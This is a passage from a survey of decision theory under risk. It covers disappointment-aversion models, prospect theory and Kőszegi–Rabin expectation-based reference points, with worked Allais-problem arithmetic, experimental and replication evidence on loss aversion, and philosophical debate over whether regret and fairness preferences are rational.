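where X is the gamble's uncertain outcome and the sign ⁺ means that negative amounts count as zero. The left side is expected elation and the right side is expected disappointment, scaled up by 1 + β. When β = 0 this is expected utility, and a positive β means that the person is averse to disappointment.

The definition is circular, because v depends on which outcomes disappoint and an outcome disappoints if its utility is below v. The equation always has exactly one solution, however, and the theory can be written without the circularity. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, gives one non-circular form. Bellini and colleagues give another non-circular form, in which the person acts as though the disappointing states were 1 + β times as likely,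 with probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

For the Allais case, let utility equal money and let β = 1, so that every disappointing ticket counts twice. In L1 only ticket 1 disappoints, so the £240,900 in prizes is spread over 101 tickets instead of 100, and L1 is worth about £2,385. L3 has 67 losing tickets and is worth 82,500/167, or about £494. L4 has 66 and is worth 81,600/166, or about £492. The Allais pattern appears for any β between 0.375 and about 4.05. Unlike Bell's rule, Gul's never gives a negative value to a free chance of a prize. A chance p of winning x is worth px/(1 + β(1 − p)), which stays above zero however large β is.

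Gul derived the theory by weakening the independence axiom, and the balance equation shows what remains of the axiom. Suppose two gambles have the same v. Elation and disappointment balance at v in each of them, so they also balance at v in a lottery that yields one gamble or the other. A person who finds two gambles equally good therefore finds any mixture of them just as good. This is part of a condition called betweenness, under which a mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. If we mix each of the two gambles with a third gamble of different value, v changes, outcomes that were disappointing may become elating, and the two mixtures need not be equally good.

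Loomes and Sugden's theory can violate betweenness, a weaker condition than the independence axiom. In *Disappointment Models*, Chauveau and Nalpas (2010) keep independence only among gambles with the same expected utility. Mixing such gambles does not change that expected utility, which is Loomes and Sugden's benchmark for disappointment.

### Comparing an outcome with every other prize

Delquié and Cillo (2006), in *Disappointment without prior expectation*, dropped the idea that a person brings a single expectation to a gamble. In their theory she compares what she gets with each prize that she failed to get. The value is

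Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ) − Σ pᵢpⱼ · H(u(xᵢ) − u(xⱼ)),

with the second sum running over every pair in which xᵢ is the better prize. H(d) is the disappointment of receiving the worse prize minus the elation of receiving the better one, when the gap between them is d.

If H(d) = kd and utility equals money, a gamble with two prizes has the same value as under Bell's rule, so the values of L3 and L4 do not change. But the penalty on L1 rises from 30.03k to 45.87k, and the Allais pattern starts when k is about 0.20. If H(d) = kd² instead, the second sum is k times the variance, and the theory becomes the familiar rule of trading off a gamble's average against its variance.

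Whether someone who wins the £2,400 prize in L1 is disappointed depends on the benchmark. Under Bell's rule, she is slightly disappointed because the prize is £9 below the mean. Under Gul's rule with β = 1, she is slightly elated because it is about £15 above the certainty equivalent. In Delquié and Cillo's theory, she is both disappointed to have missed £2,500 and pleased to have avoided £0.

### Why menus don't matter but other states do

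All these theories violate separability across states. L1 and L3 have the same prizes on tickets 1–34 and differ only on the rest. If elation adds no value and each pound below the mean subtracts 50p, the £0 on ticket 1 counts as −£1,204.50 in L1, where the mean is £2,409, and as −£412.50 in L3, where the mean is £825. The value of the £0 on ticket 1 therefore depends on the prizes on tickets 35–100.

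Disappointment theories score each gamble by itself, so unlike pairwise regret theory, they keep menu independence. The three gambles A, B and C that formed a cycle under regret theory have the same prizes and odds, so every disappointment theory ranks them equally. Adding a fourth option to the menu does not change that ranking, so a trader cannot exploit the person by adding and withdrawing that option.

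Disappointment theory also predicts the same choice whether or not two lotteries share a draw. Starmer and Sugden found that the correlation between lotteries matters little once event-splitting is controlled for, which counts against regret theory but not against disappointment theory. Event-splitting is a problem for both theories, because it changes choices without changing any prize or probability.

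### Experiments on the two emotions

These theories assume that disappointment and regret are separate feelings. In *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions* (1998), Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues tested this with three studies of students. They expected people to feel regret when they imagine having acted differently, and disappointment when they imagine that something outside their control had gone differently.

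In the first study, 130 students described an event in their lives that had caused either intense regret or intense disappointment. They then completed four sentences beginning "If only". In the regret group, 44 of 65 students first changed something about their own behaviour, compared with 26 of 65 in the disappointment group. Across all the sentences, the groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations. The two groups remembered their events as equally unpleasant, so the difference does not come from one emotion being worse. But the emotions often occurred together. Students who recalled a regret rated their disappointment at 6.5 out of 10 on average.

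The second study tested whether the imagined change causes the feeling. Fifty students read a story in which they miss a bus for a day trip after a late night, a puncture and a tram held up by protesters. Half completed sentences about how they could have acted differently, and half about how the situation could have been different. The first group expected more regret than disappointment (8.0 against 7.0), and the second expected less (5.8 against 7.0). Disappointment was almost the same in both groups, so the instructions changed only regret.

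Each student in the second study had rated both emotions, so one rating might have affected the other. In the third study, 140 students read about buying a video recorder that breaks down, and each rated only one emotion. Those who imagined acting differently rated regret 8.2 and disappointment 7.4 on average, while those who imagined a different situation rated regret 7.7 and disappointment 8.5. In both groups, the two emotions differed by about half a standard deviation. Unlike in the second study, disappointment responded to the instructions, which strengthens the case for two emotions.

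None of the three studies measured choices, and Zeelenberg and colleagues described research on anticipated disappointment as sparse. Barbara Mellers and colleagues had come closer to testing its effect on choice in 1997, when they asked people how they felt about the outcomes of monetary gambles. An outcome felt worse when the prize they had missed was better, and surprising outcomes had more emotional impact than expected ones. People's choices were also consistent with picking the gamble they expected to feel better about on average. This supports a role for anticipated emotion but does not favor any particular benchmark.

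### Tests against rival theories

Gul's theory has received the most direct tests, because it adds only one parameter to expected utility. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt describe the earlier results as mixed. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found systematic violations of betweenness in 1994, but when they allowed for random error in choices, Gul's theory fitted about as well as prospect theory. Pavlo Blavatskyy later argued that such errors could explain most of the reported violations. John Hey and Chris Orme found that the theory fitted their data poorly, while Andrea Morone and Ulrich Schmidt found that it predicted buying and selling prices better than expected utility and several other theories.

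Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt tested whether each person's β stays constant, as Gul's theory requires. They used data from 40 students in France, who chose between gambles over money, and 51 in Spain, who chose between medical treatments yielding different numbers of life-years. They first measured each person's utility function by a method that remains valid if the person weights probabilities, then calculated the β implied by each of five further answers.

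The implied β rose with the chance of the better outcome. For monetary gains, 37.5% of the students were averse to disappointment at the lowest probability and 97.5% at the highest. For life-years, the share rose from 4.2% to 91.3%. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt suggest that people do not count on an unlikely prize, so missing it hurts much less than missing a likely one.

This result also counts against Bell's rule and Delquié and Cillo's theory, in which the balance between elation and disappointment does not change with the probability. Of the disappointment theories that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's fits. With the squared D used above, disappointment and elation change the value of a two-prize gamble by 0.02g²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where g is the gap in utility between the prizes. This raises the gamble's value when p is below one half and lowers it when p is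 above. But the experiment was not designed to test Loomes and Sugden's theory, and Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt knew of no method for measuring its functions.

A later proposal, *A second-generation disappointment aversion theory of decision making under risk*, keeps expected utility as the benchmark and adds a taste for or against gambling. With two extra parameters, it can fit the Allais pattern, the reverse pattern that appears in some versions of the problem, and violations of betweenness. These results were already known, so fitting them is a weaker achievement than predicting new ones.

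Rank-dependent utility theory can also explain the students' answers, without involving disappointment. In this theory, people give too much weight to small chances of the better prize and too little to large ones. For gambles with two prizes, Bell's and Gul's rules are special cases of probability weighting, so choices between such gambles cannot show whether the cause is an emotion or a distorted sense of the odds. Loomes and Sugden's theory is easier to separate from probability weighting. In the formula above, the implied weight on the better prize depends on g, so it should change when the gap between the prizes widens and the odds stay the same, whereas in rank-dependent utility the weight depends only on the odds.

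## Reference points set by the status quo or by expectations

In disappointment theories, people compare an outcome with the other prizes in the same gamble. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people instead compare it with a reference point outside the gamble, usually what they already have. They count anything above that level as a gain and anything below it as a loss.

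Two questions that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1986 show how the reference point can affect choices. Some people imagine they are $300 richer and choose between gaining $100 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $200. Others imagine they are $500 richer and choose between losing $100 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $200. In both questions, the sure option leaves them $400 richer and the gamble leaves them $300 or $500 richer. In the original study, 72% took the sure gain but only 36% took the sure loss. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a 2025 replication, the figures were 84% and 56%. People were still more likely to take the sure option when it was a gain, but this time most took it in both questions.

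### Gains, losses and decision weights

If x is the difference between an outcome and the reference point, the usual value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The number λ measures loss aversion. Exponents below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity, so each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With these numbers, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a gain of $200 is worth 105.9. That is less than twice as much, so a sure $100 is better than an even chance of $200. The corresponding losses are worth −129.5 and −238.3. Half of −238.3 is −119.1, so an even chance of losing $200 is better than a sure loss of $100.

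Economists had usually explained caution about risk by the falling value of extra money, but this explanation works badly for modest sums. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes someone with $1 million in lifetime wealth who refuses an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550, as most people do. If a standard utility function for wealth explained her refusal, she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $100 trillion. Loss aversion explains why she refuses the smaller bet without implying that she would refuse the larger one.

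Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 version uses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 would mean no distortion. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains was 0.61, which gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.912. When there are several prizes, the person applies w to the chance of getting at least a given amount, and the weight on each prize is whatever that prize adds.

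This produces the Allais pattern without regret or disappointment. In L1, the £2,500 prize has a weight of 0.334 and the £2,400 prize has a weight of 0.577. If L2, a sure £2,400, is worth 1, then L1 is worth about 0.924, so the person chooses L2. L3 is worth 0.346 and L4 is worth 0.339, so she chooses L3. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, while going from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005. Prospect theory therefore violates separability across states even when the reference point stays fixed, because the weight on one prize depends on the others.

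### What prospect theory leaves open

Prospect theory has no rule for finding the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky mostly used the status quo, but researchers have also used an earlier status quo, such as the price someone paid for a house, or the average outcome of the chosen gamble. Kőszegi and Rabin observe that these different reference points lead to conflicting predictions.

Suppose a person can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of losing $100. If her reference point is her present wealth, she counts the premium as a loss, and diminishing sensitivity to losses makes her prefer to risk losing the $100. If she has already planned to spend $55, the premium is neither a gain nor a loss. Going uninsured would then leave her either $55 better off or $45 worse off than planned. If losses count twice as much as gains, the gamble is worth ½ × 55 − ½ × 90 = −17.5, so she buys the insurance.

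Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected. An employee who expected $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, although her wealth has gone up. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither lost anything she owned.

Kőszegi and Rabin also argue that most evidence for the status quo as the reference point fits their theory equally well, because people in those experiments probably expected to keep what they had. One example is the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than others will pay to get it. John List found in 2003 that this effect was much smaller among experienced traders of sports cards. These traders expect to part with their cards, so under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory they don't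 experience a sale as a loss.

### Consumption utility and gain–loss utility

In their model, a person who receives w after expecting r has utility

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

The first term, consumption utility, is the ordinary value of having w. The second, gain–loss utility, has the shape of prospect theory's value function. In the simplest version, μ(d) is ηd for a gain and ηλd for a loss, so η sets how much gains and losses matter compared with consumption. The model leaves out probability weighting.

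People often expect a range of outcomes, so the model compares what a person gets with everything she might have got. If she expected an even chance of $0 or $100, receiving $50 feels partly like a gain of $50 and partly like a loss of $50. Let F be the gamble that she takes and G the gamble that she expected. Then

U(F | G) = Σ pᵢqⱼ · u(wᵢ | rⱼ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome wᵢ under F, qⱼ is the probability of rⱼ under G, and the sum runs over every pair.

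Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly, so a person can plan only what she will carry out. They use two definitions of such a plan, which differ in when she commits to it.

A personal equilibrium applies when a decision maker knows in advance what her options will be but chooses shortly before the outcome, too late to change what she expected. F is a personal equilibrium if U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F) for every available F′, which means that if she expects F, no other option gives her higher utility. If several plans pass this test, she picks the one with the highest U(F | F), called the preferred personal equilibrium.

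A choice-acclimating personal equilibrium applies when she commits to a choice long before the outcome, so her expectations adjust to it. F is such an equilibrium if U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′) for every available F′. Kőszegi and Rabin think most insurance choices are of this kind, while insurance for a short car or ski rental is closer to the last-minute case.

### A coin toss for £10 or a sure £3

Suppose m(w) = w, η = 1 and λ = 2, so losses count double in gain–loss utility. The person chooses between a sure £3 and a gamble that pays £0 or £10 with equal probability.

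If she expects the gamble and takes it, her average consumption utility is 5. Four comparisons are equally likely. She gets £0 having compared it with £0 or £10, or £10 having compared it with £0 or £10, and the resulting gain–loss utilities are 0, −20, 10 and 0. Their average is −2.5, so

U(gamble | gamble) = 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

If she expects the gamble but takes the sure £3, half of the comparison is a gain of £3 and half is a loss of £7:

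U(£3 | gamble) = 3 + ½ × 3 − ½ × 14 = −2.5.

If she expects £3 and takes £3, there is nothing to gain or lose, so U(£3 | £3) = 3. If she expects £3 but takes the gamble, she gains £7 or loses £3:

U(gamble | £3) = 5 + ½ × 7 − ½ × 6 = 5.5.

| | She expected the gamble | She expected £3 |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the gamble | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| She takes £3 | −2.5 | 3 |

If she commits well in advance, she compares 2.5 for the gamble with 3 for the sure £3 and takes the £3. If she decides at the last moment, she cannot carry out a plan to take the £3, because someone who expects £3 prefers the gamble by 5.5 to 3. If she expects the gamble, she also prefers it, by 2.5 to −2.5. The gamble is therefore the only personal equilibrium. She ends up with 2.5 although 3 was available, and would do better if she could commit in advance.

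The same arithmetic with a sure sum of s shows how much her caution depends on timing. If she commits early, she takes any s above £2.50. If she chooses at the last moment, taking s is a personal equilibrium only if s is at least £4, and taking the gamble is one only if s is at most £5. Between £4 and £5 both are personal equilibria, and she prefers the plan to take s. If she has been expecting the gamble and the offer of s comes as a surprise, she takes it only if it is at least £5, the gamble's average payment, because expecting a risk makes her more willing to bear it.

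The early-commitment rule is closely related to disappointment theory. When gain–loss utility has this two-slope form, U(F | F) is the same as Delquié and Cillo's formula with H(d) = η(λ − 1)d, so their k is η(λ − 1). In the example, k is 1, which is too high to produce the Allais pattern. Without probability weighting, the model explains the Allais choices only for people with fairly weak loss aversion.

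Like Bell's rule, this one has the defect of giving a negative value to a small free chance of a prize when k is above 1. Kőszegi and Rabin defend this prediction with the example of a prisoner who is worse off with a small chance of release because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. They also cite experiments in which people valued a gamble below its worst prize. The prediction does not apply to last-minute choices, where the person takes her expectations as given and never picks a dominated option.

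### Shoes, insurance and background risk

The model can also explain why the value of a purchase depends on prices that the shopper expected but didn't face. Keep η = 1 and λ = 2, and suppose that a pair of shoes is worth $90 to her in consumption. She treats shoes and money as separate dimensions, so paying can feel like a loss even when she gets the shoes. If she didn't expect to get them, she will pay at most $60. If she was sure of getting them free, going without would be a loss, and she will pay up to $90. If she was sure of buying them for $30, she will pay up to $100, because only the amount above $30 feels like a loss. A higher expected price can therefore raise what she is willing to pay.

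Kőszegi and Rabin's theory fits data on home insurance less well. In data that Justin Sydnor analysed, a customer could pay about $100 more in premiums to reduce the deductible, the part of a claim that she pays herself, from $1,000 to $500. The chance of a claim was about 5% a year, so the extra cover was worth about $25 on average, yet most customers bought it. The theory correctly predicts that customers will pay more than the cover is worth on average, because it treats an uninsured accident as a loss but not a planned premium. But under the early-commitment rule, k has to be above about 3.2 to explain Sydnor's figures, more than three times its value in the example. Overweighting of small probabilities may explain some of the difference, and Kőszegi and Rabin accept that leaving it out makes some of their predictions about unlikely losses wrong.

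The theory also has difficulty explaining caution about small gambles when people face other risks. In a calibrated example, someone deciding at the last moment will pay $48 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100 if she faces no other risk, but only 56 cents if she also faces an unavoidable risk of up to $1,000 either way. Almost everyone faces larger risks than that, so the theory predicts strong caution about small gambles only if people consider each gamble in isolation.

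### Replications and the size of loss aversion

The choices that led Kahneman and Tversky to prospect theory have replicated well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. Of the 13 contrasts the theory predicts, 12 appeared again.

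Estimates of the theory's parameters are less stable. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. On a scale where 1 means people respond fully to changes in probability, the average was 0.68. But the estimates depended on the method of asking. For example, people were less sensitive to probability when given lists of choices than when given separate choices between two gambles. Prospect theory doesn't explain this difference. Imai and colleagues suggest that some of the distortion in how people respond to probability may come from difficulty in processing the problem. They cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people behaved similarly after he removed the risk but kept the problem equally complicated.

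Researchers disagree most about the size of λ. The often-quoted 2.25 is a median from 25 graduate students whose answers had no effect on their pay, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. They collected 607 estimates from 150 papers. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), reports an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.82 and 2.10. An earlier analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, which fitted one model to the original data from 17 articles, found a value of only 1.31.

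The measurement method may explain part of the gap. Researchers often show people a list of gambles with the same possible gain and increasing losses, then estimate λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss a person refuses. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that such lists can produce loss aversion by accident. Suppose the gain is $100 and the losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100. People who pick a stopping point at random will have an average λ of 3.47, because most of the losses on the list are smaller than the gain.

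Zeif and Yechiam first gave 400 people online an unbalanced list, and 22.8% accepted an even chance of winning or losing 6 units of money. They then gave 401 others a balanced list, which paired a gain of $6 with losses of $4 to $8 in random order, and 50.7% accepted the even bet. Across five studies with balanced lists and 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. The average λ was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for amounts such as $100. These choices were hypothetical, which may make a small loss easier to accept. Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design were strongly related to its estimate, which suggests that flawed lists do not explain all of the loss aversion in the literature.

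Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, changed only the range of amounts that people saw. People were loss averse when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20. They were not when both had the same range, and another combination of ranges reversed the effect. One explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts. With the first set of ranges, a $20 loss is the largest loss, while a $20 gain is only average.

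These results suggest that loss aversion is real for sums of around $100 or more, though with a coefficient often below 2.25, and doubtful for sums of a few dollars. This matters for Kőszegi and Rabin's explanation of caution about small risks, which depends on losses weighing more than gains even when both are tiny.

### Do people compare outcomes with their expectations?

Two experiments that Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster published in 2011 gave the theory its best early support. In the first, they gave people a mug and told them they had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. People with the 10% chance had more reason to expect to go home with the mug, and they were more likely to choose it over the pen. In the second, people given a higher chance of getting an item demanded 20 to 30% more money to give it up.

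Johannes Abeler and colleagues paid people for counting zeros in tables. Each person had a 50% chance of receiving what she had earned and a 50% chance of receiving a fixed payment instead, either €3 or €7. The fixed payment should not affect how long someone works, because extra work only raises her pay when she doesn't receive it. But if she knows she might receive €7, earning less than €7 feels like a loss. People in the €7 group worked longer, stopping after earning about €9 on average, compared with about €7 in the other group. Many people stopped when their earnings exactly matched the fixed payment.

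Later experiments gave weaker support for the theory. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in 2016, neither Ericson and Fuster's result nor Abeler and colleagues' was significant at the 5% level. In 2014 Ori Heffetz and List separated the expectation of keeping an object from the experience of being given it, and found that being given it mattered more. In 2017 Uri Gneezy and colleagues extended the counting experiment to other combinations of chances and payments, and effort did not consistently change in the direction the theory predicts.

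Differences between people may explain some of these failures. In the shoe example, a greater chance of getting the shoes free raises what the shopper will pay only if λ is above 1, and lowers it if λ is below 1. A group with both kinds of people can therefore show little average effect even if every member follows the theory. Lorenz Goette, Charles Sprenger and colleagues first measured individuals' attitudes to gains and losses, and found the predicted response to expectations once they took these differences into account. Heffetz has also suggested that people may need time to absorb a probability they read on an instruction sheet before it affects their reference point. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because a researcher must now know each person's λ and how firmly she holds her expectations.

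In 2020, Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu estimated which of several rules for choosing a reference point best fitted each person's choices, without changing anyone's expectations. The 139 participants, in Moldova, chose between gambles worth up to a week's salary. The two most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, the highest amount a person can guarantee herself by choosing the right option. Few people used expectations. Participants saw each pair of gambles only shortly before choosing, which left little time for expectations to form, so the study is weaker evidence about choices that people anticipate for weeks.

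Using the security level as the reference point also violates menu independence, because the value of an option then depends on the alternatives. With a sure £3 on offer, the security level is £3, so winning nothing from the coin toss counts as a loss of £3. If we replace the sure £3 with another gamble that might pay nothing, the security level falls to £0 and winning nothing is no longer a loss. Option values also depend on the alternatives in regret theory, but there the person compares the options state by state.

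### Machine-learned models of risky choice

Most of these experiments used a small number of gambles that researchers designed to test a particular theory. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues instead collected people's choices online for more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. They then trained neural networks, which can learn functions of almost any shape, to predict the choices. Some networks could learn only a utility function, as in expected utility theory, and others could also learn a weighting function, as in prospect theory. In the least restricted networks, the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair.

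With enough data, networks in the form of prospect theory predicted people's choices better than those in the form of expected utility, and networks that allowed for context predicted them better still. Peterson and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that people do not give each gamble a fixed score. They built a simpler model that switches between two utility functions and two weighting functions depending on the pair of gambles, and it predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. This context dependence violates menu independence but doesn't have to involve regret, since a person might use a different method for gambles that are hard to compare.

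Tobias Thomas and colleagues questioned part of this interpretation in 2024. They found that when one gamble was clearly better than the other, people in the online dataset chose it less often than people in a laboratory study, which suggested that the online participants were choosing more randomly. When they added a model of random choice to a network trained on the laboratory data, the network predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. Some of what the original networks learned therefore probably reflects noise in the online dataset, and predicting the choices more accurately is not enough to show that people's values depend on context.

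## Whether preferences about what might have been can be rational

How people choose does not settle how they ought to choose. Someone who takes L2 and then L3 in the Allais problem, or who would rather toss a coin for the kidney than award it directly, violates expected utility theory. Some hold that she has made a mistake, others that the theory has been applied to a poor description of her outcomes, and others that the theory is wrong about what rationality requires.

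### Are these preferences mistakes?

Savage came to think that the Allais preference, which he had once shared, was an error of judgement. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa agreed that people who choose this way should correct themselves. Allais had meant the problem as an argument about rationality, not just a prediction about behaviour. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of his claim. In the weak version, taking L2 and then L3 is as rational as choosing in line with expected utility. In the strong version, it is the only rational pair of choices for some people. Even the weak version, if true, means that rationality does not require everyone to follow expected utility theory.

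The error view is most convincing when people change their minds once they see the problem clearly, as Savage did. It is less convincing in the kidney case. A doctor who prefers the coin toss already knows that exactly one patient will get the kidney whichever option she picks, so there is no confusion to clear up. To show she is irrational, a critic needs an independent argument for separability, and Samuelson's argument relies on a premise she rejects.

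### Redescribing the outcomes

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that if regret or fairness matters to a person, it belongs in the description of her outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure £2,400 is then a different outcome from getting nothing after turning down a gamble. In the ticket table, L1 yields "£0 with regret" on ticket 1, while L3 yields plain "£0". L1 and L3 therefore no longer match on tickets 1–34, so the sure-thing principle doesn't connect the choice between L1 and L2 to the choice between L3 and L4. Similarly, "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "Ann gets the kidney by direct award".

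Raiffa had considered this move in 1968 and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if theorists can reinterpret outcomes without limit, they can make any choices satisfy the axioms. The theory would then neither predict choices nor set a standard of rationality.

Broome answered that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A person may therefore distinguish a fair award from an unfair one, but not two identical prizes that came in different envelopes, unless she has a reason to care about the envelopes.

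Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that calling a preference about what might have been "rational" could mean either that it fits the person's other aims, whatever they are, or that the aims themselves are justified. The first reading rules out few preferences, and the second requires a theory of which aims are justified, which most decision theorists do not try to provide.

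Another problem, which James Dreier raised, is that a reason that would justify someone's choices may not be her reason. If she took L2 and L3 because she misread the table, her choices are not rational just because regret could have justified them. An alternative is to distinguish outcomes only where the person herself cares about the difference. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this rule but doubt that she could always report which distinctions she cares about. She might say that she feared regret without having any view on whether "£0 with regret" is a separate outcome.

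The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Broome's rule because someone might prefer one of two outcomes even though rationality requires her to be indifferent between them. If the theory treats them as a single outcome, it cannot represent her preference and therefore cannot classify it as irrational.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription protects the sure-thing principle only by making it irrelevant to the case. Redescription does not explain why anyone would take L2 and then L3. An explanation would have to include the other regrets in the table, such as the regret of someone who takes L2, draws ticket 20 and misses out on an extra £100. But neither regret theory nor disappointment theory explains the Allais choices while keeping the principle, as redescription was supposed to do. Regret theory includes all of these regrets but does not produce the choices on shared tickets,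 and disappointment theory produces them only by violating the principle.

### Sen's cake and tea

Redescription works better for two examples that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1993. In the first, a guest is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. Offered three slices, she takes the middle-sized one, but offered only the two smaller slices, she takes the smallest. In the second, someone would rather go to an acquaintance's house for tea than stay at home, but she stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

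Both people violate the contraction property, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Sen concluded that we cannot judge whether choices are rational from their formal pattern alone, because we also need to know what the person is trying to do.

The two examples involve different kinds of menu dependence. For the guest, the menu determines which slice it would be rude to take. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura modelled such cases by removing the options that a social rule forbids and then applying ordinary choice theory to the rest. In the tea example, the menu provides information about the host. Bossert treated accepting the invitation as an uncertain option that could lead to tea in a house with cocaine or in one without it. Someone who prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea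 in a house with cocaine, can rationally accept the first invitation and refuse the second.

These examples show that menu dependence can be reasonable, but not that every form of it is. The holder of L1 learns nothing new about her own prizes from seeing that L2 was available, and taking L1 breaks no rule of politeness. If regret gives her a reason to avoid L1, it must be because the feeling itself is bad, or because she cares about what she could have had.

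### Acts that nobody could perform

Redescription also causes a technical problem for Savage's theory. His derivation of expected utility assumes that people have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including acts that yield the same outcome in every state. Broome called this the rectangular field assumption.

Suppose one of the outcomes is "Ann gets the kidney, but Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way". Savage's theory then requires an act that yields this outcome on both heads and tails. But if Ann gets the kidney either way, Bob would not have got it had the coin landed differently. Similarly, no lottery can yield "£0, having just missed an almost certain prize" on all 100 tickets, because then there would be no prize to miss. The theory therefore requires people to rank acts that are impossible by definition.

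Bradley and Stefánsson also object that calling an outcome "fair" does not explain what makes it fair. They want one account of both problems, whereas Broome adds regret to the outcomes in one case and fairness in the other.

### Jeffrey's desirability formula

Bradley and Stefánsson build on a decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced in 1965. Jeffrey did not separate acts, states and outcomes. He treated all of them as propositions, which can be true or false, and gave each proposition A a desirability:

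Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · Prob(w | A).

Here w ranges over possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and Prob(w | A) is the probability of w given that A is true. The desirability of A is therefore the average value of the ways A could be true. An act is a proposition that the chooser can make true.

Because the probabilities depend on A, Jeffrey's theory can handle acts that affect which state occurs, such as taking the drug that makes recovery more likely. It also doesn't require an act for every assignment of outcomes to states, so it avoids the problem of impossible acts.

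However, this alone does not allow the preference for tossing a coin. If Ann getting the kidney is equally desirable however it happens, and likewise for Bob, the toss is again only as desirable as the average of the two awards. The formula does allow "Ann gets the kidney and there was a toss" to be more desirable than "Ann gets the kidney and there was no toss", but we still need a reason why the toss makes a difference.

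### Adding what would have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson locate the difference in what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. They therefore replace each possible world with a list of worlds:

⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩.

Each possibility is a list of worlds. The first world, w, is the actual one, and each of the others is the world that would be actual if a particular supposition were true, such as that the coin landed tails. Each list has its own probability and utility, so two lists with the same actual world can have different utilities. Jeffrey's formula still applies, with lists in place of worlds.

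In the kidney case, the suppositions are heads and tails. If the coin in fact lands heads, the world under the supposition of heads is simply the actual one, an assumption called centring. Each list then comes down to what happened and what would have happened on the other side of the coin. The preference behind tossing the coin is

Des(heads, Bob gets it; on tails Ann would have) > Des(heads, Bob gets it; on tails Bob would have).

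For example, we can assign a utility of 1 to every possibility in which the other patient would have got the kidney, and 0 to every possibility in which the same patient would have. The toss then has a desirability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and each direct award has a desirability of 0. The toss's desirability is still an average over its two possible results, but those results no longer have the same utilities as the direct awards.

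Bradley and Stefánsson describe the Allais preference in a similar way. Winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the rejected option would have guaranteed a prize. Winning nothing from L1 is therefore worse than winning nothing from L3, because L2 guaranteed a prize and L4 did not. Regret theory compares the £0 only with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket, and on ticket 1 that is £2,400 in both cases. Bradley and Stefánsson's comparison includes what the other option would have paid on every ticket, so it can produce the Allais choices even on shared tickets. It violates menu independence as well as the sure-thing principle, because replacing L2 with a riskier option would make the £0 in L1 less bad.

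Their theory still rules some preferences out. They use the mathematician Ethan Bolker's 1966 theorem, which gives conditions under which a person's preferences maximise some desirability function. One condition, averaging, requires that if A is better than B and they can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them. A second condition, impartiality, concerns how preferences reveal which propositions the person thinks equally likely. Someone who prefers the coin toss can satisfy both conditions.

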